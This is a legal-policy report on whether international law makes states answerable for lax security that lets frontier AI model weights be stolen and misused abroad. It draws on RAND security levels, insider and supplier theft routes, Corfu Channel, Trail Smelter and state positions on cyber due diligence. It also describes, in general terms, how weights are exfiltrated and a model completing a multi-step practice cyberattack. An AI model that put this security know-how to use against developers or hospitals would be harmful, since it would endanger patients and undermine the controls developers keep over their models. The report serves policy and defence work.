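# State duties under international law to prevent the theft of frontier AI model weights from private companies

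## What are frontier model weights, and what would it mean for a state to answer for their theft?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models and keep their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on computers they own or rent. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer. A thief could therefore steal a copy from a company in one country and use it to harm people in another, who had no say in how well the company guarded the weights.

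International law has rules on what a state owes other states when private people under its jurisdiction cause harm abroad. It is unclear whether those rules make a government answerable for lax security at an AI company on its territory, and no court has ruled on the question. The answer depends largely on what a careful government could have known and done, so this section begins by explaining what model weights are.

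### What a copy is worth

Training starts with a huge set of numbers that do nothing useful. Software runs large amounts of text and other data through them, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts the numbers slightly, over and over. The result is a file of billions of these numbers, called parameters, which represent the model's knowledge, as CBS News explains in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

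Most of the expense comes before that file exists. A report on protecting weights by the research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a US cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that price, the reported cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Those models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs explains why a thief would rather copy a model than build one.

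The thief still needs hardware to run the file, as well as the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that uses the numbers. RAND did not consider either much of a barrier. An engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the weights.

A copy is also dangerous because the developer loses control over how people use the model. While a company runs a model on its own machines, it can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. Anthropic did this when it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News. Someone who runs the weights on their own hardware avoids these controls and can also remove the safety training. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once a user has the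 weights. He was talking about weights that companies publish on purpose, but a thief would have the same kind of file.

The theft of model weights cannot be undone the way the theft of a painting can. Police can seize the painting and return it to the museum, but if they seize a hard drive with stolen weights on it, they still do not know how many other copies exist. The company also keeps its original, so it may not notice the theft for a long time. A government that wants to protect foreigners from a stolen model therefore has to do most of its work before the theft.

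Frontier models run to terabytes, which RAND notes makes unauthorized copying easier to spot or block. If hardware caps the outgoing connection at one megabyte per second, transferring a single terabyte takes more than eleven days. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive to legitimate use.

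### How weights get out

RAND listed 38 ways of attacking a company to reach its weights and found that attackers had already used the vast majority of them somewhere. For the purposes of state responsibility, these can be grouped into four broad routes.

Outside intrusion is the most familiar route to theft. Attackers exploit a flaw in software, steal a password or trick an employee. Skill helps, but it is becoming less scarce. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express, reports that in July 2026 three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. From there they got into internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI told Reuters that this repository does not contain model weights.

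Insiders have fewer defences to get past. A foreign service or criminal group can bribe or extort an employee, or get its own candidate hired. In 2024 US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with uploading hundreds of confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two China-based companies, as ABC News reported in *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In October 2026 the FBI turned its attention to an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. His attorney denies any foreign plot. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026).

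An attacker who cannot get into a developer may also get into one of its suppliers, the firms that provide its data centers, software, chips and maintenance. US senators considered both insiders and suppliers when they wrote to AI firms about China in April 2026. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) quotes their letter to Amazon, which is both a developer and a major cloud provider. In the letter, the senators ask how many Chinese nationals at Amazon have privileged access to weights.

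Error can also expose weights, as when someone misconfigures a server or makes a second copy for convenience and leaves it in a less secure place. RAND treats a forgotten copy as enough to defeat an otherwise thorough defense, and says more generally that heavy spending to block one route of attack does not make up for a gap in the defense against another. Similarly, a law that made developers patch their software but ignored who they hired would leave weights exposed to theft by insiders.

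### The five security levels

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers a system should be able to keep out. This report uses them throughout because they give lawyers and governments a way to describe how secure a company was.

| Level | What the system should withstand | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones attacking at random |
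| SL2 | Most professional but opportunistic attacks, of moderate effort or without a specific target | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations they can mount more than 100 times a year |
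| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The strongest states, in the handful of operations they care about most |

RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart the attackers specified for its level, and a system at SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach for the time being, and reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable state attackers.

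RAND did not say which level any given model should have, and it said it did not intend to write a compliance standard. Its later work, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), proposes 262 specific controls for that level. Saying that a company was at SL2 describes its defenses, but whether a government broke the law by tolerating SL2 requires a separate argument.

Outsiders also do not know how secure the companies are. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* put most frontier developers somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on SL4, but called this a personal estimate. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a US think tank, told a congressional hearing that the United States could not protect its weights if China decided to steal them, according to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*,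 from the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP. The two assessments are compatible, because a company can be secure against criminals and still be unable to stop a determined great power.

### Known thefts, and things that resemble theft

Very few leaks of frontier weights are publicly known. RAND counted one case, "and arguably two", in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited Meta's language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

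On September 30, 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for an account of their defenses. He warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity. Alper, who reported on the letters for Reuters (published in French as *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*), noted that few cases of stolen weights are known.

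A short list of known cases is not very reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and the most advanced intruders typically stay hidden for years. A company that finds a breach also has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Khanna probably would not have asked if Congress already had a reliable count. But secrecy is not evidence of theft. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies should do more to protect AI companies from foreign spies. That shows concern about spying, but little about whether anyone has already stolen a frontier model.

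Much of the American complaint about China concerns a different practice, distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) later concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

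A distiller questions a model through the service its developer sells, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate the original, more or less well. It never obtains the developer's weights, but politicians tend to treat distillation and weight theft as the same thing. *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026) lists distillation beside intellectual property theft among China's "illicit means", and even RAND includes distillation among its 38 attacks. Securing a data center does not prevent distillation. The defense is to police accounts, and a government's duty to make companies do that, if one exists, would need a separate argument. Here "leak" means an unauthorized copy of the weights leaving the developer's control, whether by hacking, insider theft or error.

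Deliberate publication is not a leak either. Many developers, especially Chinese ones, release "open-weight" models that anyone may download, and in July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, urged policymakers not to prohibit this. Once a developer has published a model, guarding the remaining copies is pointless. Publication can also weaken a legal claim over the theft of another model, because if a freely available model could have done the same damage as the stolen one, the victim will struggle to show that the theft made any difference.

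### When a theft becomes a state's wrong

The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, set out the basic rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on many of them as statements of customary law, the binding rules that arise from what states do and accept as law. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations under international law.

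The most obvious claim, that a state is responsible for a company's poor security, usually fails because international law doesn't normally attribute a private company's conduct to the state. A state is responsible for what its ministers and police officers do in office, but licensing a company, taxing it and having the power to shut it down don't make the company's acts the state's own. (There are exceptions, for instance when a company acts on the government's instructions.) So when an engineer leaves a server exposed, the law treats that as the company's carelessness, and the injured state needs to find a failure in the government's own conduct. For example, the government may have had no security rules for AI developers, or never enforced the ones it had. Its intelligence service may also have known of a planned break-in without any official warning the company.

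Such an omission is wrongful only if the state had a duty to act. The leading candidate for that duty is the no-harm rule in customary international law, which requires a state to take care that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not cause significant harm to other states. Lawyers call this standard of care due diligence.

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which means the state must make a proper effort but can meet the duty even if the harm happens anyway. Under an obligation of result, any theft that led to harm would put the state in breach. The ILC's commentary on Article 14 explains that duties to prevent an event are usually best-efforts obligations, which require the state to take reasonable or necessary measures but not to guarantee success. A case against a government would therefore have to show that it failed to make a proper effort, as well as that the weights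 were stolen.

Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs. A government that supervises its AI companies badly, however recklessly, has therefore not breached the duty until then. Since the no-harm rule concerns significant harm to other states, the relevant event is arguably the damage abroad, which may come months after the theft.

### A running example

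Suppose a company has its seat and management in State A and keeps a copy of its frontier model's weights in a data center in State B. In the first variant, criminals steal the copy. In the second, State C's intelligence service steals it. Someone later uses the stolen model to break into and disable hospital computer systems in State D, and patients die.

State A is the developer's state, State B the host state, and State D the injured state. Neither A nor B intended these events, and no official of either state handled the file.

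Hospitals are a realistic example. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned that hospitals and companies could soon be at risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). Even without help from a frontier model, the WannaCry attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries and reportedly hit 40 percent of health care organizations, RAND notes.

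The arguments State D can plausibly make depend on who stole the weights. If the thieves were criminals, SL3 security would likely have stopped them, so State D can point to known measures that A or B could have required. If State C made the theft a top priority, A and B can reply that only SL5 would have been any use, and that RAND thought SL5 unattainable in 2024. But a duty to make an effort still applies when the effort might fail, and a government that required nothing can't easily argue that its best efforts would not have been enough.

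## Does international law already require states to stop private harm to other states?

State D must identify a duty that State A or State B owed it before anyone stole the weights. Lawyers usually look for that duty in two old cases, which they often cite together although the duties differ. *Corfu Channel*, a case about naval mines, concerns what a government must do once it knows of something wrongful on its territory. *Trail Smelter*, a case about factory fumes, concerns the damage a lawful business does across a border, and the no-harm rule grew out of that case.

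### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On October 22, 1946, four British warships sailed north through Albanian waters in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu. The Royal Navy thought the route was safe because it had swept the channel for mines in 1944 and checked it again in 1945. The destroyer *Saumarez* struck a mine, and the *Volage* struck another while towing the *Saumarez*. Three weeks later, British minesweepers cut 22 recently laid mines in the channel. Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, and put the number of dead at 44. The court's summary, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, gives 45.

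Nobody ever established who laid the mines. Britain barely pressed the suggestion that Albania had done it, since Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. It argued instead that two Yugoslav warships had laid them with Albania's connivance, but the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* found this unproven. Britain's fallback argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever had laid them. The court agreed, inferring this mainly from Albania's close watch on that stretch of coast.

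The court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. It reasoned that a government that knew about the minefield had to notify shipping in general and warn the approaching warships. The judges accepted that a general notice might have come too late if the mines had been laid the night before, but Albania's coastal authorities could still have warned the British squadron when they saw it coming, and they did nothing. The court derived these duties from general principles, including considerations of humanity, the freedom of shipping, and a principle lawyers have quoted ever since, that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights.

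The court held Albania responsible for its own failure to warn ships about the mines, so Britain did not have to prove who laid them. This part of the case helps State D, which could likewise bring a claim without identifying the thief.

The rest of the analogy is weaker. The mines lay in Albanian waters and did their damage there, whereas in the running example only the theft certainly happens in State B. Copying a company's file breaks State B's criminal law and injures the company, but it is hard to name a right of State D that this violates. The attack on the hospitals plausibly does violate State D's rights, but the attackers could launch it from anywhere. If they run the stolen model on servers in State B and the authorities there know it, *Corfu Channel* fits State B well. If the servers are in another country, State D's best *Corfu Channel* claim is against that country, which may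 have had nothing to do with the theft.

The two cases also differ in what the state knows. Albania knew about a minefield, whereas officials in State B may know only that a company's security is poor. A government that learned of the theft and told nobody would be the closest parallel to Albania.

### The smelter at Trail

Sulphur dioxide from a private Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and timber in the US state of Washington. The two governments agreed by treaty in 1935 to arbitrate the dispute. In 1938 the tribunal awarded the United States $78,000. In 1941 it held that no state may let its territory be used so that fumes injure another state's territory, provided that the case is serious and the evidence clear and convincing. It also set limits on how the smelter could operate in future.

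In its 1941 decision, the tribunal also put the principle more broadly, stating that a state has a duty at all times "to protect other states against injurious acts by individuals" within its jurisdiction (quoted in Coco and de Souza Dias, *'Cyber Due Diligence'*, 2021).

Courts and the ILC later turned this into a general rule of environmental law. The ILC restated the duty to prevent significant transboundary harm in its 2001 Prevention Articles on hazardous activities. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a case between Argentina and Uruguay, the ICJ traced the duty to the diligence that every state owes in its own territory. In discussing the ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, Columbia Law School describes the no-harm rule as imposing obligations of conduct.

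This line of authority suits State D's complaint much better. It applies to governments that allow a private business to operate, even if the business does nothing illegal. The duty also starts before the harm, so State D could argue that States A and B should have made the company secure its weights. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives two conditions for exercising diligence in practice: the state has power over the source of the risk, and it knows of the risk or anticipates it. Before the theft, States A and B can both meet these conditions, because they can regulate the company and it is well known that criminals and foreign intelligence services want its weights. After the theft, neither state has much power over a copy that someone else holds.

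The rule is harder to apply to State D's case because a criminal comes between the company and the harm. The smelter at Trail damaged farms directly, with fumes from its normal operation, whereas a data center's normal operation does not harm State D. People die only because a criminal steals the weights and that criminal, or another, uses them to attack a hospital. The smelter's fumes were also physical pollution, and most of the rule's later history concerns rivers, air and climate. State D would be asking a court to extend the rule from pollution to a digital product, and from harm a business causes to harm others cause after stealing from it.

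### How states apply the old cases to cyberattacks

Governments have argued for years over whether either case applies to cyberattacks, and those arguments are the closest available guide to how they would respond to a claim about stolen weights.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known statement that a binding duty exists. A group of international lawyers wrote it at the initiative of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research center in Estonia. Its Rule 6, which the experts took from *Corfu Channel*, requires a state to exercise due diligence so that nobody uses its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, for operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The Manual is not a treaty, and Rule 6 gives State D less protection than it first appears to. EJIL: Talk!'s *A general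 obligation of due diligence in international law?* (2024) points out that the experts accepted that the principle requires states to end harmful operations but not to take preventive steps. A government could therefore comply with Rule 6 without having any security rules for AI companies.

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts agreed on a norm in very similar words, that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for internationally wrongful acts by digital means. The General Assembly endorsed the group's report by consensus. The experts labelled the norm voluntary and non-binding, and a group from 25 states kept that label in 2021. Jack Kenny, a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, considers this strong evidence that states do not think they have such a duty. In *Cyber Operations and the Status of Due Diligence Obligations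 in International Law* (2023), he concludes that scholars who claim otherwise are describing the law they would like to have.

A customary rule needs state practice and *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires that practice. Many governments have now published their views, and CCDCOE's *Due diligence* lists twelve states that treat due diligence as an obligation in cyberspace, including France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. Austria, Costa Rica, Denmark, Ireland and Romania have also published statements in favor. In January 2024 the African Union adopted a common position that describes diligence as an obligation of conduct, and the European Union's statement takes the same view, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Divergent Digital Futures*. The two organizations have 82 members between them. Support for the obligation therefore extends beyond a few European states, although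 a common position is weaker evidence of what each member believes than that member's own statement.

On the other side, CCDCOE names Israel, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and Canada as states that have presented diligence as a voluntary norm, though their positions differ. Israel says that diligence is not at present a binding rule for cyberspace. New Zealand is "not yet convinced" that a binding duty exists, and adds that any such duty should apply only when a state actually knows of the malicious activity. The United Kingdom sees too little state practice to support a customary rule. Canada says that the UN's description of the norm as voluntary does not rule out a binding rule, and that it is still studying the matter.

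Classifying these statements takes some judgment. CCDCOE counts Australia among the states that accept an obligation, but EJIL: Talk! lists it among those using non-mandatory language because Australia wrote that a state "should" take reasonable steps.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, have less clear positions, and their entries in the CCDCOE collection date from 2021. The United States said it had not identified the practice and *opinio juris* to support a general obligation of due diligence, but added that a state notified of harmful activity coming from its territory "must take reasonable steps" to address it. China declared that no state "shall" knowingly allow its territory, or digital facilities and data under its government's control, to be used for activities that undermine national security or interests. That sounds mandatory, and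 "interests" is broader than the "rights" in *Corfu Channel*. EJIL: Talk! nonetheless reads the Chinese statement as consistent with a voluntary norm.

The American position matters particularly because many of the leading developers are American. A state that persistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming can avoid being bound by it. It is debatable whether the US statement counts as such an objection, since it says only that the evidence is missing.

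Even the governments that accept a binding duty mostly describe it as a duty to stop an attack. Norway says there is no legal basis for a general obligation to prevent cyber operations. Ireland goes somewhat further and would require preventive measures when a state knows of an identifiable risk that people in its jurisdiction intend harmful operations. Costa Rica expects states to have basic protective measures, such as cybercrime laws and an emergency response team. None of them mentions a duty to make private companies guard dangerous property. According to EJIL: Talk!, only Costa Rica and Norway invoke the rule on transboundary harm, while the others overwhelmingly cite *Corfu Channel*. The *Corfu Channel* theory therefore has more support among governments, but it fits State D's case less well than the transboundary harm rule.

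Israel resisted the environmental analogy by arguing that a government can oversee a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private and decentralized. This argument may not carry over to AI. Frontier weights are private too, but the companies that develop them resemble the power plant more than the internet in one respect. They are few and known, and they hold the weights in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity.

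### Fitting a theft into the cyber rule

CCDCOE and its related pages break the *Corfu Channel* duty into six elements, and a claimant must establish all six. Applying them to State B shows where State D has difficulty.

| Element | The theft in State B | The attack on State D's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| The act is contrary to the victim state's rights | Doubtful, since the company is the victim | Probably |
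| It takes place from or through the state's territory | Yes | Only if the attackers use servers or networks in State B |
| It would be unlawful if the state did it itself | Probably not toward State D | Yes |
| It has serious adverse consequences for the victim state | Not yet | Yes |
| The state knows or should know of it | Perhaps, once the company reports it | Unlikely in advance |
| The state could act but fails to take all feasible measures | Yes, if it required no security | Little remains to be done if the copy is abroad |

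The theft meets the location element and the attack meets the damage element, but neither event meets all six. State D would have to persuade a court to treat the theft and the attack as one course of events.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 07* considers a similar case, in which unknown attackers leak hacking tools that belong to a state's intelligence services. Another state's military then uses the tools in a ransomware campaign that causes heavy losses around the world. (WannaCry similarly used an attack method that had leaked from the US National Security Agency.) *Scenario 07* concludes that here too it would be difficult to establish that the first state had breached its duty of diligence.

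Their main reason was remoteness, because a leak harms nobody until a malicious actor uses the tools, and by then the first state no longer has sole control of them. They also found no unqualified obligation to keep such tools from third parties, and they were unsure whether the losses were serious enough. They did accept that the state knew about the leak and that it failed to take a feasible step by not telling software makers about the flaws the tools exploited.

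State D has a stronger case than the victims in that scenario in one respect, because dead patients are plainly a serious consequence. Its case is weaker in another, because the hacking tools belonged to the government that lost them, whereas neither State A nor State B ever held the weights. If lawyers who accept the binding duty doubt that a state breaches it by losing its own weapons, State D can't expect to persuade them easily that a state breaches it when a company loses model weights.

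### The patchwork argument and its critics

Coco and de Souza Dias think due diligence is a standard of care that belongs to many separate rules. They would therefore ask which of those rules protect other states and individuals from harm online, rather than whether states have agreed to a rule called "cyber due diligence". They also argue that all of international law applies to cyberspace by default unless states have agreed otherwise, so nobody needs to find a new cyber rule.

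This gives them a patchwork of four sets of duties: those from *Corfu Channel*, the no-harm rule, duties to protect human rights within a state's jurisdiction, and duties under the law of armed conflict, such as taking precautions against the effects of attacks. The last two do little for State D. Its patients are not in State A or State B, which makes a human rights claim hard to bring, and the law of armed conflict does not apply when criminals rob a data center in peacetime.

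Coco and de Souza Dias read the other two rules broadly. They take *Corfu Channel* to include a duty to prevent harmful acts as well as stop them, arising once a state knows or should have known of the act. They also take the no-harm rule to cover significant harm to people and property as well as the environment. On that reading, State D needs to show only that an existing rule covers the new danger, and doesn't need a treaty on AI or any cyber-specific custom.

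EJIL: Talk! published a long reply to this kind of argument in May 2024, and Kenny's article makes a similar case. Part of the reply concerns what the ICJ decided. The famous passage in *Corfu Channel* is a few lines long, and the judges never elaborated on it. The case was about ships exercising a right of innocent passage. The court referred to *knowingly allowing* a use of territory, so a duty to prevent acts the state doesn't know about goes beyond what the court said. In the *Bosnia v. Serbia* genocide case of 2007, the court said that duties to prevent vary in content from one instrument to another, and that it was not setting a general rule for all of them. Kenny adds that states appearing before the ICJ invoke particular treaties and customary rules, never a free-standing duty of diligence.

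The *Corfu Channel* point is fair, since Albania's counsel had conceded that Albania would be responsible if it knew about the mines, which left the judges little reason to explain the duty at length. But the judges listed the freedom of maritime communication separately from the obligation about territory, which would have added little if it applied only to shipping. Even EJIL: Talk! admits that nothing in the passage confines it to the sea. In 2015, *A Low-Intensity Due Diligence Principle for Low-Intensity Cyber Operations?* claimed that "everybody agrees" the passage expresses a general principle. That claim is plainly too strong after Kenny's article, though the general reading still has wide support.

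The reply's other concern is where a general duty would end. A banking collapse or an epidemic in one country can ruin others. In the post's examples, the United States might have to prevent every harmful use abroad of ChatGPT or a voice-cloning tool, and China might have to do the same for TikTok. Any failure might then entitle other states to take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that an injured state may use to press a wrongdoer to comply. It would also be odd for states to spend years negotiating duties on particular risks if a general duty already existed.

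These examples are evidence against a duty to prevent every kind of harm, but weaker evidence against a duty limited to significant harm from hazardous activities. Due diligence requires only reasonable effort, so a government would not be responsible for every fraud someone commits with a chatbot. Several of the examples also involve speech or trade, which states have good reasons to leave alone, whereas hardly anyone thinks a government should let a company store a dangerous model carelessly. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, likewise treats harm prevention as a general customary rule.

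The critics have a strong point about evidence. *Trail Smelter* shows that states accept a duty about fumes, and later cases show that they accept it for the environment. To extend the duty to stolen software, State D would need to show that governments act on it because they believe the law requires them to, and so far it could cite mostly statements. Coco and de Souza Dias can answer that a general rule does not need new proof for each technology, but this assumes that the rule was already general, which Kenny denies.

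### What a foreign ministry could assert today

Immediately after the hospital attack, State D's safest request would be to the state hosting the servers the attackers are using. State D would identify the servers, describe the harm and ask the government to shut them down. The Netherlands has said it could make such a request under the due diligence principle without first establishing that any state was behind the attack. The United States rejects the general obligation but says that a notified state must take reasonable steps, and Canada expects a state to respond once it is aware. Few governments could refuse outright without contradicting something they or their allies have published.

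A letter to State B about the theft could also quote State B's legal position, if it has one. If State B has said that its duty extends to activities it should have known about, State D can ask what State B knew about the break-in and when. If State B's position resembles New Zealand's, the ministry would have to show that State B actually knew about the break-in.

The hardest letter for State D's ministry to write is one accusing State A and State B of breaking the law by tolerating weak security before the theft. The ministry could base this claim on the no-harm rule and cite Norway, which applies the duty to transboundary harm from hazardous activities "regardless of the nature of the activity". It could also cite Costa Rica, which extends the rule to non-physical harm done through digital technology. State A and State B would reply that the rule belongs to environmental law and that a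 thief, not the data center, caused the deaths. State D has reasonable answers to both points but cannot cite a judgment that accepts them, so it could present the claim as a serious interpretation of customary law, not settled law.

The ministry should also expect other governments to hold it to what it writes. If State D has data centers of its own, the next victim of a stolen model may quote the letter back to it. But customary international law develops partly through governments making such claims and responding to them. Even if State A rejects the protest, it would be some evidence that at least one government believes the duty exists.

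## Does frontier AI development count as a hazardous activity?

State D's complaint about lax security rests on the no-harm rule, whose fullest written version is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Article 1 limits the Articles to activities that international law does not prohibit and that "involve a risk of causing significant transboundary harm through their physical consequences". Storing a frontier model's weights probably meets every part of that definition except the requirement of physical consequences.

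The Articles never became a treaty. The General Assembly only took note of them, as Pemmaraju recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). He led the Commission's work on the topic, as special rapporteur, when it finished them. State D would cite the Articles as evidence of customary law, so a gap in their wording would weaken its case but not necessarily defeat it.

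### A lawful business with a dangerous product

No rule of international law prohibits a company from training a frontier model or storing its weights. That helps State D, because the Articles apply only to lawful activities. The International Law Commission wanted a threatened state to be able to demand precautions without first arguing that the activity was illegal. It also made clear that poor precautions do not turn a lawful activity into a prohibited one, and that a threatened state cannot veto the activity. State D can therefore demand better security for the weights while accepting that State A may have an AI industry.

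State D should define the activity narrowly, because a court would struggle to treat everything an AI company does as a single hazardous activity. Much of that work endangers nobody abroad, and the harms that AI can do vary widely. The examples in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran 2026) range from a chatbot defaming an Australian mayor to attacks on critical infrastructure, and the paper argues that AI risks are more varied and changeable than those in sectors such as finance or healthcare.

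The International Law Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities to the Articles but decided against it. New technology would soon make the list out of date, and apart from a few fields such as nuclear power, the risk depends mainly on how and where someone carries out the activity. On that reasoning, State D should object to the storage of weights that could do serious damage. The company's security is then part of how it carries out the activity, so the same weights are a greater hazard at SL2 than at SL4.

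State D can easily show harm in another state. Article 2 defines harm as harm to persons, property or the environment, and the two states need not share a border. It wouldn't matter if the attackers ran the stolen model on a computer inside State D, since the company stored the weights elsewhere. "Significant" harm must be more than detectable, though not necessarily serious, and must have a real and measurable effect on something like human health or industry. Patients' deaths clearly qualify. Kreuzer would also count smaller losses together, because the *Trail Smelter* tribunal assessed damage to trees over several years. On that view, a long series of minor ransomware attacks might qualify too.

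Article 2 combines the probability of an accident with the size of the damage. A high probability of significant harm meets the test, and so does a low probability of disaster, but a very low probability of merely significant harm does not. This test is hard to apply to model theft because nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that thieves will take a particular model and kill people with it, and Tran thinks both the likelihood and the severity of AI risks are indeterminate.

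However, the Commission did not require a precise number. It defined risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, even if the people running the activity underestimated the danger. It also recognized that an activity can become risky later, and gave the example of an earthquake making a safe reservoir dangerous. A file of weights could also become more dangerous without anyone changing it, for instance if researchers found a way to make an old model much better at hacking.

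### How much damage a stolen model could do

The best evidence concerns cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a practice network on which a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and in May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10. If every step were equally hard and the model had only one try at each, the April result would require a success rate of about 96 percent per step.

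Ten runs are too few to show how much better the newer version was, and success on a practice network doesn't prove that a model could take over a working hospital's systems while people tried to stop it. But a thief would not need the model to succeed every time, because they could run it as often as their hardware allows, against as many hospitals as they like.

In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework. In September, in *Path to Astra*, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical, the level above. Such a classification is a company's judgment of its own product, so a court should use some caution in relying on it as a measure of the model's capabilities. It is more useful as evidence of what an informed observer could have known. A government would find it hard to call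 the danger of a theft unforeseeable after the developer had publicly classified the model this way.

The evidence for biological weapons is weaker. A randomized trial reported in February 2026 tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory work and found no significant improvement on its main measure. This result does not rule out a smaller effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and it is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a newer one. Still, State D couldn't cite it as proof that a stolen model would make biological attacks much easier.

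State D therefore has better evidence for a claim about the hospital attack than it would for one about an engineered pandemic. For the hospitals, it can point to models repeatedly completing long attacks and argue that a theft would create a substantial probability of significant harm. For a pandemic, it would have to rely on the provision for low-probability disasters, and mostly on expert judgment about how low the probability is. Storing an old model no better than one anybody can download adds very little risk, so it probably falls outside Article 2 under either argument.

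### Physical consequences

The International Law Commission limited the Articles to physical consequences to keep the subject manageable and to exclude harm that governments do to each other through monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. In the commentary, it also required a physical link between the activity and its effects abroad. The activity must itself have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow from that quality. A working group of the Commission had already used the phrase "physical consequences" in its 1996 draft.

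State B's lawyers would argue that State D's claim falls outside Article 1 because the harm does not flow from any physical quality of the activity. The Articles would apply if the data center's cooling system leaked chemicals into a river that flowed into State D. But the patients die because of the information in the weights, and that information would be the same on any kind of drive.

State D could reply that the consequences were physical, since hospital equipment stopped working and people died. This fits the definition of harm in Article 2, but the commentary requires the activity itself to have a physical quality, as well as its results. The argument that software is physical too, because a file consists of tiny physical changes in a storage device, is weaker. A bank transfer is physical in the same sense, and the Commission plainly meant to exclude monetary harm.

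State D's better argument is that customary law is wider than the Articles. *Cyber due diligence in international law* (2022), a report from the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC), makes this case in detail, pointing out that the Commission limited the Articles for practical reasons and did not decide that states may ignore other kinds of harm. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first special rapporteur on the topic, explained in 1983 that state practice outside physical harm was not yet developed enough. He also insisted that nobody had meant to confine the topic to ecology, so State D need not show environmental damage.

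The Netherlands also questioned the limit. According to Kreuzer, it told the Commission in 2000 that it doubted the word "physical" was broad enough, and it has since said that the rule covers non-physical harm in cyberspace. ELAC adds that states have long accepted duties about communications technology. A 1927 convention, for example, required them to operate radio stations without interfering, as far as possible, with other countries' radio services.

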